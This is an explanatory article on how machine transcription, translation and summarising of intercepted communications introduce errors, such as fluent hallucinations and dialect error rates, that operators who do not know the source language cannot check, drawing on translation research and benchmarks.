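# Acting on Machine Translations and Transcripts of Intercepted Communications That Cannot Be Verified

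## What is automated decoding of intercepts, and why can the operator not check it?

An intercept is a call, radio message or text that an army, intelligence agency or police force captures on its way to someone else. Automated decoding uses software to turn it into readable text, through decryption, speech recognition, translation, summarising or a combination of these. An operator then reads the result and must decide what to do. The operator may be an analyst, a field commander or a police officer, and often does not know the original language.

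*Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2025) describes how American intelligence analysts sort foreign-language documents. There are too many for people who know the language to go through, so people who know the subject but not the language read machine translations and pass on whatever looks relevant. These operators therefore make the first decision about whether a document matters by reading the machine output on their screens instead of the original.

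### One call, step by step

In an invented example, two men talk in Persian on mobile phones. One asks when a third man is coming. The other pauses, then answers that he will tell him on Friday.

Intercepting a call produces a recording and data such as the time, the phone numbers and perhaps the phones' locations. Telephone networks often carry only part of a voice's frequency range and compress what they carry, so some of the sound that distinguishes an "f" from an "s" is lost before any software processes the recording. A poor signal can remove whole words.

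If the call is encrypted, the next step is decryption. The right key recovers the original data exactly, and a wrong key produces noise that nobody would mistake for speech. There may still be gaps where the signal dropped out, or doubtful words if cryptanalysts have only partly broken an old cipher, but modern decryption hardly ever produces a plausible sentence that the speaker never said. The later steps all involve guessing, and an operator who thinks of the whole process as "decoding" may assume they are just as reliable.

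Speech recognition turns the sound into written words. The recogniser compares many possible word sequences with the audio and typically returns a single hypothesis for translation (Jones, Shen and Herzog, 2009, *Machine Translation for Government Applications*). The other readings are lost, even where the second-best was nearly as likely as the best. A plain transcript also can't record a pause before an answer, sarcasm or a raised voice. In the invented call, the man's question was clear when spoken but is ambiguous in the transcript, because the Persian words for "when" (*key*) and "who" (*ki*) sound different but share one spelling.

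Translation has to resolve that ambiguity with less evidence than the recogniser had. Martindale and Carpuat happen to use the same word to show how Motrans, an older program based on dictionaries and rules, works. Motrans prints "who/when" and leaves the choice to the reader. A modern neural system normally prints one of the two in a fluent sentence, with no sign of the other. Suppose it prints "Who is coming?"

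The last step shortens the text for a busy reader. A summary of the call might read, "Second speaker will reveal the visitor's identity on Friday." That is a reasonable inference from the translation, but it is wrong. Both men knew who the visitor was but had not settled the date. The hesitation that might have interested an investigator was lost two steps earlier. Instead of a summary, some systems provide only a flag that marks the call as relevant or a score that moves it up a queue.

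Each step takes the previous step's guess as its input, so errors accumulate. If speech recognition, translation and summarising each preserved a sentence's meaning 90% of the time, and their failures were independent, all three together would preserve it about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Real failures are not independent, because a misheard word makes a bad translation more likely, and a later step can sometimes use context to repair an earlier error. The operator sees only the final text and cannot tell which step introduced an error.

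Jones and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory saw this happen in tests for US Army intelligence in 2007. Soldiers had to fill in a screening form from a translated interview. In one exchange a local man gave his name as Abdul, and the speech translation system produced "milk a mechanic and I am here I mean yes". Soldiers who worked from such output recognised names with about 30% accuracy, against a usual pass mark of 70%. Their scores rose clearly when the researchers gave the translation software an error-free transcript, which means that much of the damage came from speech recognition. The software is long obsolete and was not designed for interviews of this kind, so the 30% is no guide to present systems, but recognition errors still carry into the translation in the same way.

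Less information can be lost between speech recognition and translation. Jones and colleagues gave the translation system several possible transcripts instead of one and got better translations in international evaluations. Some newer models translate audio directly into English text, which avoids the information lost in transcription but leaves no transcript for anyone to inspect. Text messages don't need speech recognition, but they are not necessarily easier to translate. Martindale and Carpuat chose online comment threads for their study because short colloquial messages depend on the rest of the conversation and often differ from what translation systems have learned.

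### The vocabulary of error

The *adequacy* of a translation is how much of the original meaning it keeps, and its *fluency* is how natural it sounds, whether or not it is correct. If the speaker said that he is not coming on Friday, "him Friday no come" is adequate but not fluent, while "he is coming on Friday" is fluent but reverses the meaning.

A small loss of adequacy can reverse a message's meaning. One of the test passages that Jones and colleagues used stated that the American warship USS Cole had received no telephone threats before it was attacked. The machine translation garbled the negation. Everyone who read the human translation answered correctly that there had been no warning, and everyone who read the machine translation got it wrong.

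A *hallucination* is output that reads well but has no basis in the source, such as the sentence "see you at the market tomorrow" when a speech recogniser produces it from ten seconds of engine noise. In an ordinary mistranslation, the output is a bad version of something in the original. The boundary is loose in practice, and staff of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, note in The Next Wave's *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025) that specialists do not agree on a precise definition of hallucination.

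For transcripts the usual measure is the *word error rate*. One counts the words that the transcript gets wrong (substitutions, S), leaves out (deletions, D) and adds (insertions, I), and divides by the number of words actually spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "do not send the trucks before Friday morning" and the transcript reads "do send the trucks before Friday morning". One of the eight words is missing, so the word error rate is 12.5%. A transcript that wrote "lorries" for "trucks" would have the same rate. The measure counts each wrong word equally, however much it changes the meaning, so a low rate over a whole recording is weak evidence that any one line is accurate.

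*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it, or to stop looking for such reasons. A detective shows it if he knows a suspect was in custody on Friday but starts to doubt the custody record after reading a transcript that has the man calling from home that day. *Calibrated trust* rises and falls with how often the output is right on the kind of material at hand. An analyst has it if she relies on the software for news bulletins, where it has been accurate, but is cautious with slangy phone calls, where it has not. Martindale and Carpuat tested calibration by checking whether analysts' stated confidence in a judgement predicted its accuracy. The two opposite failures are over-reliance, which means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct output.

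### What stands between the operator and the original

The most obvious obstacle is not knowing the language. An operator who cannot read Persian cannot compare the English with the Persian, and has to rely on the cues that Martindale and Carpuat name, which are how fluent the text is, whether it fits the rest of the document, and whether it fits what the reader knows about the world. These cues can expose an absurd error but not a plausible one, and in the invented call "Who is coming?" is as plausible as "When is he coming?"

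Even an operator who knows some of the language may have no access to the recording. Offices can easily share a flag, a summary or a translated extract with each other and with units in the field, but the audio may stay in the system that collected it, under separate access rules. Without the audio, the operator cannot notice the pause or hear that the word was *key* and not *ki*.

Short deadlines and large volumes both make it hard to check translations. A patrol commander with a translated radio message may have only minutes to act on it, while an analyst may have days but thousands of items to review. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) quotes David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, as saying, "Volume has always been a problem." Checking every item against its source would require language analysts, who know the source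 language and can compare the output with the original, but the agencies turned to software because those analysts were scarce.

Secrecy prevents an operator from checking a translation as a civilian might, by pasting the intercept into a public translation website, asking a neighbour who speaks the language, or ringing the speaker to find out what he meant. Outsiders cannot easily judge the tools either. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Intelligence Agencies' Use of Human Language Technology* (2023) examined how defence intelligence agencies use these tools, but the public can read only its title because the report contains classified information.

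The lack of feedback is the least visible of these gaps. People learn how far to trust an instrument by finding out when it was wrong, but the sorting procedure that Martindale and Carpuat describe reveals only one kind of mistake. A translator who receives an irrelevant message will discover the error and may complain, but if the analyst discards a message because the machine mangled the sentence that mattered, nobody translates it and nobody learns of the loss. An analyst who adjusts to these complaints will tend to discard more messages, and so miss more that matter. Action in the field also gives ambiguous feedback. When police search a house because of a translated call and find nothing, the translation may have been wrong, or the suspects may have left an hour earlier.

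### Scanning, reporting and direct action

How much this matters depends on what the operator does with the text. *A (Proposed) User Study on MT-Enabled Scanning* (Martindale, 2022) draws on twenty years' experience with machine translation in the US government to describe the normal order of work. Analysts first scan the documents, separating those worth a human translation from those with nothing to report. Language analysts then produce an official translation of the relevant ones. No one writes a report passing the content on as intelligence for others to use until that translation is done.

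Scanning tolerates a good deal of error because the decision is close to a yes or no. Martindale gives an example of one message with two machine translations. In the first, the writer wants to go to lunch at noon. In the second, he has to brief a general on HIGH NOON, the name of a project. An analyst looking for news of the project would discard the message after reading the first version but forward it after reading the second. If a message is wrongly forwarded, a translator loses some time but catches the mistake. Wrongly discarding a message may do far more harm, because it never reaches the translator and could have been the only warning of an attack.

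Unlike scanning, reporting needs every detail to be right. Suppose a speaker mentions fifteen trucks forty kilometres away, and the machine output gives fifty trucks forty miles away. The error hardly matters for scanning, because the message is still about trucks and somebody should translate it. In a report, it more than triples the size of the convoy and moves it from 40 to 64 kilometres away, and a reader who plans around it has no reason to suspect a mistake. Martindale wrote in 2022 that reporting directly from machine output was "not currently acceptable but tempting", since it would let an agency get through more material and neural translation often looks good enough.

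Martindale's later experiment with Carpuat supports this caution. Twelve working analysts who read Persian comments through a single neural translation correctly identified whom a comment was about in nearly 80% of cases, but its attitude towards them in only 70.5%. Their answers got worse as the questions required deeper understanding. The researchers recommend that agencies continue their practice of not reporting from machine output until someone who knows the language has verified it.

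Direct action means that the operator stops a car, makes an arrest or fires a weapon based on the output, with no report and perhaps no translator in between. It needs the same accuracy as a report but allows less time to achieve it, and it can do irreversible harm. Press accounts of Israeli operations in Gaza have made it the most disputed of the three uses. Refusing to act also carries risk, because an intercept that warns of an ambush may be right.

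These uses are less distinct than the workflow suggests. An analyst who forwards a document often adds a note, for example that it seems to be a progress report on HIGH NOON, which is already a claim about the content. Summarising software goes further by turning each scanned item into a finished English paragraph, which looks like a report before any language analyst has seen the source.

### From dictionaries to large language models

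Rule-based programs, the oldest of the four generations of translation software, are still in use. They look up words and phrases in dictionaries and combine them by fixed rules. Developers built the Persian version of one such program, Motrans, from electronic dictionaries in the mid-2000s and still add names, technical terms and slang. Analysts across the US intelligence community can use it through a platform called CyberTrans. Its English output is poor, but each word comes from particular words in the source.

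Statistical translation systems, the state of the art when Jones and colleagues wrote in 2009, learn from millions of sentences paired with their translations. The first pairs came from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. Given a foreign sentence *f*, the system searches for the English sentence *e* that maximizes P(*f* | *e*) × P(*e*). The first factor is higher when *e* matches the source, and the second is higher when *e* resembles other English, so the formula scores something like adequacy and fluency separately. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used this approach to translate Arabic television news well enough for staff who knew no Arabic to route items to a linguist.

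Neural systems replaced the two factors with one network that writes the translation word by word. Translations became much more fluent but, as Martindale and Carpuat recount, the risk of output detached from its source also rose. Large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on text of every kind, have the same problem. They can also translate, summarise and answer questions in a single pass, which merges several steps of the chain. Patel (2026) criticises their use in foreign intelligence surveillance on civil liberties grounds, arguing in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that it erodes the rules meant to protect Americans.

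The public record shows wide adoption but few details. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) requested records on the NSA's use of AI, it cited officials who said that the agency had used AI "for a very long time", and it listed intercepted calls and texts among the material that the agency may process this way. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, September 2026) reported that the agency expects AI to do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster". According to ExecutiveBiz, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered intelligence agencies to speed up their purchases of AI, and the NSA is setting up an AI mission centre. The agency's deputy director promised that a human would always "double-, triple-check" the models' output, as quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). He was speaking of compliance with the law, which an English-speaking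 reviewer can check, but output can comply with the law and still be mistranslated. The NSA Office of the Inspector General, in its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025), described the agency's governance of AI as still evolving and saw room for stronger oversight.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded the company LILT a contract to expand its AI translation of foreign-language material. DefenseScoop quotes a description of the platform that includes support for "direct action missions", but the use it documents is the translation of an army staff course for Latin American officers, which tells us little about intercepts. The Pentagon has also made deals to run commercial LLMs on its classified networks, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Biometric Update's *ICE seeks AI platform to analyze billions of investigative records* reports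 that in August 2026 the US immigration enforcement agency ICE asked companies about a system that would take in live wiretaps, location data and social media data, and let investigators query billions of records in ordinary language. The request was market research, and ICE has not committed to buying anything.

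## Why does a fluent translation not show that it is correct?

Readable output does prove something at one step of the chain, which is decryption. In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, worked out how many enciphered letters a codebreaker needs before only one sensible reading is left. He called this length the *unicity distance*:

U = H(K) / D

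H(K) is the codebreaker's uncertainty about the key, in bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys. D is the redundancy of the language, meaning how much of each letter a reader could have predicted, in bits. If all 26 letters were equally common and followed each other at random, each would carry log2(26), or about 4.7 bits. An English letter carries only about 1.5 bits, because some letters are much more common than others and earlier letters help predict later ones, as *q* predicts *u*. The redundancy is therefore about 3.2 bits per letter.

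A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter with another, in the same way throughout the message. There are 26! possible keys (26 × 25 × 24 × ... × 1), so H(K) is log2(26!), or about 88 bits. Dividing by the redundancy of 3.2 bits per letter gives about 28 letters. A wrong key turns the message into a more or less random string, which rarely looks like English. With each further letter, only about one in nine of the remaining wrong keys still gives something sensible (2^3.2 ≈ 9), and after 28 letters there is on average less than one left. Shannon assumed a lower redundancy but allowed for short messages not using the whole alphabet, and got about 27 letters. The experimental data he could find put the figure between 20 and 30.

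In a short message, a wrong reading can look more probable than the right one. Shannon took a text picked at random from a book, enciphered by shifting every letter by the same number of places, and tracked how probable each reading was as more letters were included. Such a cipher has only 26 keys. After three letters, four readings were still fairly probable. After four letters, two were left, and the wrong one was more probable, at 63% to 37%. After the fifth letter, only the right one remained.

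Shannon drew a rule from this for judging claimed solutions. A solution is trustworthy if its key makes sense of much more text than the unicity distance. If the text is about that length or shorter, the solution is "highly suspicious", because the analyst may have read it into the letters. His example was the supposed ciphers that link Francis Bacon to Shakespeare's plays. By the same formula, a modern cipher with a 128-bit key has a unicity distance of 40 letters, so an operator who sees a few lines of readable decrypted text can conclude that the key was right.

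No amount of text is enough to break a *one-time pad*, a cipher whose key is random, as long as the message and never reused. In the intercept QKZMRV, each letter of the key has shifted one letter of the message along the alphabet. The key QRGMPL decrypts it to ATTACK, and the key ZGGEAR decrypts it to RETIRE. Every other six-letter word also has a key, and all the keys are equally likely. Intercepting the text does not change the probability of any possible message, so a codebreaker who concludes that the message is ATTACK is relying entirely on his prior expectations.

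### Why the test does not carry over to translation

Readable English is a good test of a decryption because decryption has no bias towards English. Even a program that tries one key after another in search of English-looking text cannot produce a false reading of a long message, because the number of keys is limited and none of the wrong ones turns the message into English. A translation system, by contrast, can write any sentence. Its developers trained it to predict the next word of human translations, so it tends to write good English whether or not the translation is faithful to the source.

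More text settles whether a cipher has been solved correctly, but not whether a transcript or translation is correct. Shannon compared an enciphered message to one sent over a noisy line, but noted that a key usually comes from a finite set and stays the same, while noise keeps arriving and can take any form. A codebreaker who has found the key from the first half of a message can read the second half. A speech recogniser that gets the first minute of a call right has useful context for the second, but static can still wipe out a word that can't be determined from the first minute.

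Decryption also shows only what the sender wrote. The English translation of a decrypted Persian text message may still be wrong, even if the message is certainly authentic.

### Expectation against evidence

Bayes' rule gives a simple model of how a fluent error arises. The rule combines how well each reading fits the evidence with how likely each reading was beforehand. For two readings A and B of the same recording:

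odds of A over B = odds before hearing the audio × (fit of A to the audio / fit of B to the audio)

Suppose a caller says "bring the goats". The audio favours "goats" over "coats" by 3 to 1, but "coats" was much more common in the training data, so the system starts with odds of 20 to 1 for "coats". Combining the two gives odds of 20 × 1/3, or about 6.7 to 1, for "coats". The system prints "bring the coats", and the page doesn't show that the audio favoured "goats".

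That is a reasonable guess if the system's expectations match how the speakers talk. Among people who mention coats 20 times as often as goats, "coats" would be right in about 87% of such cases, and a recogniser with no expectations would do worse. But if the callers are herders who mention both equally often, "goats" is right 75% of the time, and the system still prints "coats". Intercepts often come from small groups with their own trades, nicknames and code words, so how often they use particular words is likely to differ from the training data.

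The worse the audio, the more the system relies on expectation. If static makes both words fit the sound equally well, the odds for "coats" go back up to 20 to 1, so the system favours the wrong word more strongly than it did on the clearer recording. If there is no usable sound, the system has only expectation to rely on, as with the one-time pad.

The rule models the system's behaviour, not its code. The statistical translation systems of the 2000s did multiply two such factors, but a neural network has no separate numbers for expectation and fit. Researchers can still test the rule's prediction by removing the sound of a word from a recording and checking whether the word appears in the transcript anyway.

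*Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions* (Sailor, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six speech recognition models on English recordings of talks, meetings and audiobooks. The researchers replaced the sound of one word or short phrase with silence and measured how far the probability of the correct word fell. Depending on the model, the original sound no more than doubled the word's probability, compared with silence, for 33% to 49% of the single words that the model had transcribed correctly. When the models transcribed the edited recordings, they still produced 76% to 83% of the fifth of words that depended least on their own sound, but only about 1% of the fifth that depended most on it.

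The Bayes model predicts this, although the sound on either side of the gap may also have helped, and Sailor and colleagues do not claim that the models guessed from the wording alone. Filling gaps this way is also useful, since these words were correct. But to an operator, a word supplied by context looks the same on the page as one that was clearly audible. A low word error rate does not help the operator distinguish them either. Across the models and recordings, Sailor and colleagues found practically no relation between the error rate and the share of words that depended little on their sound. Granite Speech 4.1 had the lowest error rate of the six models but the second-highest share of such words.

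### What makes a system lose the source

Unfamiliar input is the oldest known cause of hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the term in machine translation to work from 2019, in which researchers altered an input sentence and got a translation unrelated to the input. A spelling mistake, a slang word or a missing full stop can make a sentence too different from those the system has learned to translate. The dissertation *When Good MT Goes Bad* compared early neural systems with the statistical systems they replaced, and found that the neural ones more often produced fluent translations that did not adequately convey the original meaning. Adapting a system to the kind of text it had to translate reduced these errors.

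Dialects are unfamiliar input too. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), people checked translations by five large language models between Bangla and Sylheti, a related language with little training data. Adding guidance on the dialect to the prompt lowered the share of hallucinated output only from about 15–17% to about 13%.

Noise makes fluency weaker evidence of correctness, as the Bayes model describes. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested two English speech recognisers on recordings with telephone compression, echo, bursts of noise and other damage. One transcript had "a diamond sword" where the speaker had mentioned a dinosaur. Another began a sentence about a tiger's roar with "the general war", and an analyst scanning for military news would probably have forwarded it. Fluent inventions like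 these were rare in both systems.

The same researchers also disabled parts of the recognisers. Without the last layer of the network that processes sound, the systems lost almost all connection to the audio, but they produced garbled fragments or repeated the same word. An AI judge classified 354 outputs from these and related experiments, and none was a fluent invention. So losing the audio is not enough to produce a hallucination. The recogniser must also turn what is left into good English, and these two had little capacity for that. One does not use its own earlier words at all, and the other uses them only through a small network. Recognisers built on large language models are better equipped to turn poor evidence into a sentence.

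When a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) describes a test by Barański and colleagues in which the speech recogniser Whisper produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. The text often consisted of repeated acknowledgments, fillers or phrases that sound like film subtitles. The paper also cites research that found more hallucination in recordings with long pauses. Phone calls contain many pauses, and people put the phone down to fetch something or leave the line open in a car. If the recogniser fills one of these gaps with "okay, okay", the transcript shows a man agreeing to a plan when he may not have been listening.

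The subtitle phrases appear to come from the training data. A system trained on many captioned recordings is likely to produce common captions when it has nothing else to go on. Martindale and Carpuat likewise note that hallucinations in machine translation often come from the training data. An operator who has seen the same stock phrase in several unrelated transcripts has some reason to suspect it, but can't make that comparison with only one transcript.

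### What large language models change

Many newer speech recognisers connect a network that processes sound to a large language model that writes the text. The language model has been trained on an enormous amount of writing, so it strongly favours likely wording. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) examines hallucination in such systems and tries to reduce it by tying the text more closely to the timing of the sound. In tests for *HalluAudio* (2026), many models that accept audio produced fluent, specific transcripts of recordings without intelligible speech, ranging from everyday remarks to long passages on unrelated subjects. Some models did respond that they could not tell. The paper attributes the invented transcripts partly to training, which seldom includes explicit examples where the right response is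 to report nothing.

A language model's learned expectations about its task can also cause errors. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) defines hallucination as a failure in which expectations about language or task override the audio. Its examples include models that translate part of a recording instead of transcribing it, or carry out an instruction spoken in the recording. Unrequested translation matters for intercepts because many people switch languages within a call, and a switch can show that a third person has come into the room. The paper deliberately collected cases in which models had failed, so it cannot show how common these failures are.

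A larger language model does not necessarily rely less on the audio. Sailor and colleagues tested six models, and Audio Flamingo Next, a general-purpose model and the second largest, had the smallest share of words that depended little on their sound. How developers connect the audio to the language model, and what they train it on, may matter more than its size.

In translation, large language models fail somewhat differently from earlier systems. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison in which their hallucinations were mostly output in the wrong language, added text, or failed attempts to translate. An operator who does not know the source language will still notice output in the wrong language or a refusal. Added text is harder to notice because an extra sentence seems more credible when it follows a correct one. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next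 Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested recent commercial models on languages with little training data. Some hallucinations were on the right topic but otherwise unrelated to the source, and others were built around a single key word. Analysts often search for key words, and in these sentences the key word is correct but everything said about it is invented.

*Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of translation from Sinhala into English, sorts hallucinations by how much of the source survives. Suppose the original says that Karim will bring the documents on Friday. A fully detached translation might be about the weather. A strongly detached one keeps the topic but invents the facts, such as Hassan bringing the documents on Monday. What the paper calls a fluent hallucination stays even closer to the source but reverses the logic or swaps the roles, so that somebody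 brings the documents to Karim. Errors are harder to notice the closer the output stays to the source. An operator who knows that the call was about documents can reject the translation about the weather but has no reason to reject the other two.

Researchers can partly see this detachment inside the software. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) looked for symptoms of hallucination in how much the source words and the words already written contribute to each new word. Some detection tools use the same idea and flag sentences to which the source contributed very little. The finished sentence on an operator's screen does not include this measurement.

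### How later steps hide an early error

An early error often leaves the text visibly garbled, and a later step can make the text fluent without correcting the error. In the US Army tests, any soldier could see that Abdul's answer, "milk a mechanic and I am here I mean yes", had come out wrong. A current language model, asked to turn the same words into readable English, could plausibly write "Malik, a mechanic, confirms that he is here." The name would still be wrong, but nothing in the sentence would give a reader reason to doubt it.

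Each step also interprets the text it receives using its own model of what is likely, which can hide signs of an earlier error. If the recogniser outputs "bring thirty coats for the feast", a careful reader might find the mention of coats odd and ask for the recording. If a summariser turns that into "speaker arranges clothing for guests", the reader never sees the odd wording.

A reviewer who compares the English summary with the English translation will not find a mistranslation that appears in both. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* sets out the usual definition, by which a summary contains a hallucination if it includes something that the input document does not support. A summary that faithfully repeats a mistranslation contains no hallucination by this definition. Only a comparison with the Persian recording would show that both the summary and the translation are wrong.

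### Believability

How readers respond to such output depends on its *believability*, or how likely they think it is to match the original when they do not know the source language. Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021) introduced the term in *Machine Translation Believability*. They had 63 professional translators rate machine translations of TED talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean. The translators first rated each segment's fluency and believability without seeing the source, then rated its adequacy with the source.

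Believability correlated more strongly with fluency (0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with adequacy (0.73). Fluency and adequacy correlated at 0.69, so a fluent translation was more likely to be right than a clumsy one. This link may well be weaker with current systems, because they write nearly everything fluently, whether or not it is correct.

About 22% of the inadequate translations in the study were believable. That figure is not an estimate of how often today's software misleads people. The researchers chose older systems that they expected to produce misleading output, and they counted a segment as believable or adequate if it scored above a translator's own average. Still, even professional translators accepted some of the wrong translations when they judged only the English.

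One line in the talks concerned a film called *Sputnik*, whose negative escaped a fire because it was downtown. In one translation, the film was "downtown, didn't look, never touched", which keeps the main facts but reads so badly that a reader might reject it. In another, "putnik" was an interactive film. That translation is wrong and leaves out the fire's outcome, but readers found it more believable.

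Plausibility, or whether the content makes sense, seems to explain why the translators' judgements did not always follow fluency. They rejected about 7% of the fluent segments, including one that proposed eating a human body, and believed about 10% of the clumsy ones, such as "there was a fire on 9 days ago". In *Responsible Gist MT Use in the Age of Neural MT*, Martindale (2020) describes believability as a combination of fluency, plausibility and human judgement. She considers an error dangerous when the output is believable in its context, the reader lacks the means or motivation to verify it, and the text informs an action. She also thought that truly misleading output was rare and that neural translation was worth the risk for getting the gist of a text.

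How plausible a translation seems depends on what the reader knows and expects. "Bring the coats" seems ordinary to someone who knows nothing about the callers, but would puzzle an operator who knows that they are herders in midsummer. Such knowledge is an operator's best defence against a bad translation, but it exposes only errors that conflict with it. If the same operator expects an arms delivery and the output reads "bring the rifles", nothing in it would make him doubt the translation. Errors that fit an operator's expectations are therefore the most dangerous, because he will probably take them as confirmation.

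The danger grows if the operator's expectations also influence the software's output. An operator can tell a language model in the prompt who the speakers are and what they are suspected of. This context can improve a translation, as the guidance on Sylheti did, but it can also make the output more likely to match the suspicion. The operator may then count the same suspicion twice, first in the prompt and again when he judges the result plausible. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that a call is about weapons, and the translation mentions weapons. If the software produces such a mention for 90% of calls about weapons and 10% of other calls, his estimate should rise to 90%. If the prompt has increased the rate for other calls from 10% to 60%, his estimate should rise only to 60%.

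## How often is the output wrong, and on what material?

An operator needs measured error rates to do such a calculation for real calls. Results in public tests of recent software range from a serious error in one passage in six, when a strong system translated written text, to seven wrong words in ten, when the best of 14 speech recognisers transcribed Iraqi Arabic. These figures are for different steps, translation and transcription, and are based on different kinds of error, but the results for each step also vary widely with the material.

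### Written text

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition in which systems translate texts they have not seen before. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compares 60 systems on news, social media posts, fiction, online videos and other material. For most language pairs, professional translators marked minor and major errors in passages of roughly 100 words. Across all the translations checked, major errors averaged 0.3 per passage from English into Ukrainian, 0.9 into Russian and 1.7 into Icelandic. Ordinary text would probably produce fewer errors, because the organisers looked for difficult documents and then kept the half on which the systems' translations differed most.

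These averages include weak systems. The best one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, equalled or beat the professional human translation in 10 of the 16 language pairs. It scored 83.4 in Russian, compared with 70.5 for the human version, but only 77.6 in Icelandic, compared with 87.5. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) also reports that machine translations now surpass the human reference on measures of accuracy. The human versions in WMT contain errors too, and the people who score them often disagree. For Russian, the correlation between different annotators' scores of the same translations was only 0.36. Still, an operator who distrusts a translation of a news article just because a machine wrote it is probably being too cautious.

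Harder text raises the error rate even when the software stays the same. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) had people check one strong system's translations of two WMT test sets. Tom Kocmi helps organise WMT and also works for the AI company Cohere. The checkers found at least one major error in 15.8% of passages from the 2024 set and 24.0% of passages from the harder 2026 set. For Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, the share rose from 19.7% to 34.9%. Different people did the checking in different months, which may explain some of the increase.

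All the language pairs in the 2025 competition started from English, Czech or Japanese, and none had English as the target. An English-speaking operator needs translation into English. Software usually writes better English than Icelandic, so he may see fewer clumsy sentences than the WMT scores suggest. But he also needs the software to interpret Persian or Arabic correctly, which a test with English originals does not measure. Persian appeared only as a target language, in a part of the competition without human scoring.

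Automatic scores are a poor substitute for human checks. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for every human-scored language pair except Bhojpuri. Human judges gave its Chinese 88.2 out of 100 but its Egyptian Arabic only 3.2. GPT-4.1 scored 77.0 for Egyptian Arabic. The WMT organisers suspect that Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained it to score well on the same kind of automatic measure. Cohere's team compared several such measures with human judgements of 24,000 translated segments. The best measure agreed with people on whether one translation was better than, worse than or tied with another in only 51% of cases. An agency that buys a tool because of its automatic score for "Arabic" therefore knows little about how the tool will handle a dialect.

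Political scientists who track wars through foreign-language text face a problem much like an intelligence analyst's. In *The Devil is in the Details*, Osorio, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) took 11,326 sentences from UN Security Council documents on human rights, terrorism and the protection of civilians. UN translators had already produced English, Arabic and Spanish versions. The researchers translated the sentences again with four common tools, then used ConfliBERT, a language model specialised in political conflict, to sort the UN and machine versions by subject.

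ConfliBERT sorted machine translations about as well as it sorted the UN's own English. When it had to pick out sentences about conflict or cooperation, it scored 0.927 on the best English translations from Arabic and 0.929 on the UN's English, where 1 means it found every relevant sentence and flagged no others. With five categories to choose from, it did slightly better on English translated from Spanish (0.69) than on the UN's English (0.68). The researchers attribute this to the translation tools replacing rare and specialised words with common ones, which made the sentences easier to sort. This supports an operator using machine translations to scan material but not to report on it, since a specialised word may be the type of weapon or the legal status of a prisoner. However, the sentences were formal prose by diplomats, and the study measured how well software sorted them, not people.

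Current models also make mistakes that a bilingual reader would notice at once. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 such cases in 109 languages. One English sentence says that two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine noun for the nurses in Czech, even though holding a men's record means they are men. Gender is also a problem when translating from Persian, whose pronouns do not distinguish "he" from "she", because English usually requires a choice. The collection cannot show how often models fail, since it includes only texts that at least eight of ten machine translations got wrong.

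### Speech

In the 2025 WMT competition, the best system for Russian scored 94.8 on fiction and 83.6 on news but 77.0 on speech, and speech received the lowest scores overall. The speech came from YouTube clips of 30 to 50 seconds, which the organisers transcribed by machine. They attribute the low scores mainly to transcription errors. They also discarded garbled texts, which an operator with an intercept cannot do.

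Error rates are much higher for the Arabic dialects that people speak at home and on the phone. *Arab Voices* (2026) tested 14 models on a range of varieties. The table gives the lowest word error rate any model achieved on each of seven of them.

| Variety of Arabic | Lowest word error rate |
|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 10.2% |
| Kuwaiti | 19.5% |
| Ta'izzi-Adeni (Yemen) | 28.8% |
| Sanaani (Yemen) | 34.6% |
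| Gulf | 53.7% |
| Mesopotamian (Iraq) | 71.2% |
| North Mesopotamian (Iraq) | 75.5% |

One model had a word error rate of 11.5% on standard Arabic and 71.2% on Mesopotamian Arabic, so a good result on news broadcasts does not show that a model can accurately transcribe a call between two men in Baghdad. Another model's rate on North Mesopotamian Arabic was 368%, or about 3.7 errors for every word spoken. The rate can exceed 100% because it counts words the model added.

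The spread seems to reflect how difficult the recordings were as well as dialect. Kuwaiti is itself a Gulf dialect, yet its lowest error rate is little more than a third of the general Gulf figure. Overlapping speech is one thing that can make a recording harder. In *Ramsa* (2026), a collection of Emirati Arabic, the tested systems did worst on a conversational programme in which people interrupted and talked over each other, with word error rates of about 73% to 79%. They did better on interviews and documentary-style speech.

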